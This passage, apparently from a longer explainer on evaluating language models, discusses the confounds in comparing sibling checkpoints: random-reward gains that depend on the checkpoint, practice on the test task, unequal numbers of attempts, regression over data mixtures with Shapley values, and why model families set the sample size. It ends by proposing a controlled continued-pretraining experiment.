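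Results varied widely around the average. Four of the eight runs from the later checkpoint reached 59.0% to 77.5%, and those four account for the average gain. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A researcher who used one checkpoint and one seed could have reported anything from a clear loss to a large gain.

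In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. With the other set, they gained 4.5 and 0.6. The difference therefore came from the models rather than the quality of the responses. Even two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy on the arithmetic problems ended far apart after training with correct rewards, reaching 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

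*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, calls the cause of the gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, especially since, according to the review, the gain largely vanished on AIME 2025. The OLMo results show that the stage of training can matter too. Qwen's response and OLMo's lack of one are therefore not fixed traits of the two families, and may have depended on which checkpoint of each the researchers used.

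### Practice on the kind of question

A model can gain an advantage on a test whose questions it has never seen if it trained on many questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

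They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 model families, which had looked very different, now improved with compute at much the same rate.

Question format explains much of the gap on MMLU. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when the evaluation compared the probabilities they gave to the possible answers. When the same questions listed the answers as options A to D, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points, so they were better at multiple-choice tests without clearly knowing more.

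Qwen's math models trained on exam questions and its code models on programming tasks, so this practice could easily give one sibling an advantage on a test. Fine-tuning both on the same practice material before the test would reveal any advantage that comes only from practice. However, the results would then show what the siblings can do after equal preparation, not how they behave as released. The extra training could also erase a real effect of the domain mixture. The problem is worse for self-reports, because training both models on answers about their internal states would overwrite the behaviour under study.

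### Equal numbers of attempts

Two models also need the same number of attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, at least one of eight independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time. Giving one sibling checkpoint eight attempts and the other only one could create a 63-point gap between identical models.

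Tu and colleagues re-evaluated seven released math models under one protocol, averaging 32 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3-1.5B's score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and STILL-3-1.5B's from 39.3% to 31.5%. But six of the 14 scores they compared went up. Polaris-7B lost 6.1 points on AIME 2024 and gained 4.6 on AMC. Scores moved up or down by an average of 4.7 points, more than many of the differences between sibling checkpoints in this field.

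These reruns show how much a score depends on the evaluation. They do not show how much of each model's gain was real, because they leave out the models that training started from. Some original scores also used a different measure. Tu and colleagues note that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points, so a comparison needs several runs as well as an equal number of attempts.

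### Regression across released models

Researchers can also look for patterns across many models instead of comparing one pair. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and recorded their size, training tokens, architecture and data mixture. For each benchmark, they trained one predictor on size and tokens alone and another that could also use architecture and data mixture. If the second predicts unseen models' scores better, the added features carry information about performance that size and tokens do not.

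The extra features reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On code generation, the error fell from 8.1 to 6.9 points. Developers had not always published their training mixtures, so Liu and colleagues also had each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and classified the results. The share of web-like text in this output had a correlation of 0.92 with the known share in the training data.

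They then estimated each feature's contribution with its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose the predicted score is 40 with no information, 50 given the number of tokens, 48 given the share of code, and 52 given both. The number of tokens adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second (52 − 48), for an average of 7. The share of code adds 8 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 5.

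By this method, more code was associated with better code generation and worse scores on several language tests, and a code share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance the two. A lower share, about 8%, was best for the language tests alone when Liu and colleagues trained their own models with 460 million parameters. Those runs broadly supported the regression, but each used only 10 billion training tokens and measured loss instead of accuracy.

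The Shapley example also shows the main limitation, which is that the method can't identify which factor caused a higher score. Token count and the share of code in the training data overlap in what they predict, and the method splits the credit for that overlap evenly between them. In practice, developers who add more code often also use newer architectures, better filtering and more tokens. If two such choices always changed together, no regression could separate their effects. When they nearly always do, the estimate depends on the few models where they don't. Liu and colleagues say that causal claims need experiments.

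The study's results also do not directly apply to the siblings in the opening puzzle. The study included only models pretrained from scratch and excluded fine-tuned versions, so its estimate is for code in the original pretraining mixture, not for trillions of tokens of code added to a finished model.

### Why the number of families is the sample size

Researchers can show that two released models differ on a test by running enough prompts. To show that a training recipe reliably produces the difference, they must repeat the training with new random seeds. A claim about code training in general requires tests on several model families, because each family's data, architecture and post-training may change the effect.

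Suppose the true effect of code training varies between families with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If a study tests $F$ families with $n$ prompts per model, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{F}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)}$$

where $\sigma^2/n$ is the error from using a limited number of prompts. Take $\tau = 10$ points and two models that each pass about half the prompts, which makes $\sigma^2$ about 5,000.

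| Families | Prompts per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

Adding three more families halves the error, while using a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces it. With only one family, researchers cannot estimate $\tau$, so they cannot tell how uncertain their general claim is. All 24,600 of ostegm's trials on the chat models come from one family, as do the trials on the code model.

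Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took this into account by treating each model family as a single group when calculating statistical significance. Liu and colleagues instead tested whether the advantage of their better predictor was consistent across 50 random seeds, and obtained values of $p$ as small as $10^{-22}$. Because every seed used the same 92 models, these values show that the result did not depend on the seed, but not that it would hold for new families.

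DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models have different bases, but DeepSeek trained both on R1's outputs, so a habit they share may come from R1 and should not count as independent evidence from two model families.

### An experiment that would isolate the mixture

A better test would start with one family of base models at several sizes, for instance 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters. At each size, one copy would train on 20 billion more tokens of code, another on the same amount of math, and a third on the same amount of general text, all with the same learning-rate schedule. A fourth would get no extra pretraining. All four would then go through identical chat tuning, with the same examples, template and number of steps.

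Comparing the code copy with the general-text copy would show the effect of training on code instead of general text. Comparing the general-text copy with the one that had no extra pretraining would show the effect of more training by itself. Identical tuning can affect two checkpoints differently, as it did in Mao and colleagues' experiments, so researchers should test every copy before and after chat tuning. They should use new tests, give each model the same number of attempts, and report every trial, with refusals listed separately.

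The researchers would repeat all this with at least three seeds and in at least two more model families. One could be OLMo, whose developers publish their training data, so the general-text copy could continue training on the original mixture. Each family would yield its own estimate of the main effect $b$ and the interaction with scale $d$. Three families are a bare minimum, because even if all three effects had the same sign, a sign test would give $p = 2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. A convincing result would also need effects of similar size, or more families.

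Combining three sizes, three mixtures, three seeds and three families requires 81 runs of continued pretraining. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, these would take about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly an eighth of what the Qwen team used for continued pretraining of its 32B code model alone. The total is lower because each run uses only 20 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 5.5 trillion in Qwen's recipe. Finding no effect would therefore not rule one out at full scale. Testing checkpoints after 2, 6 and 20 billion tokens would at least show whether an effect was still growing when training stopped.
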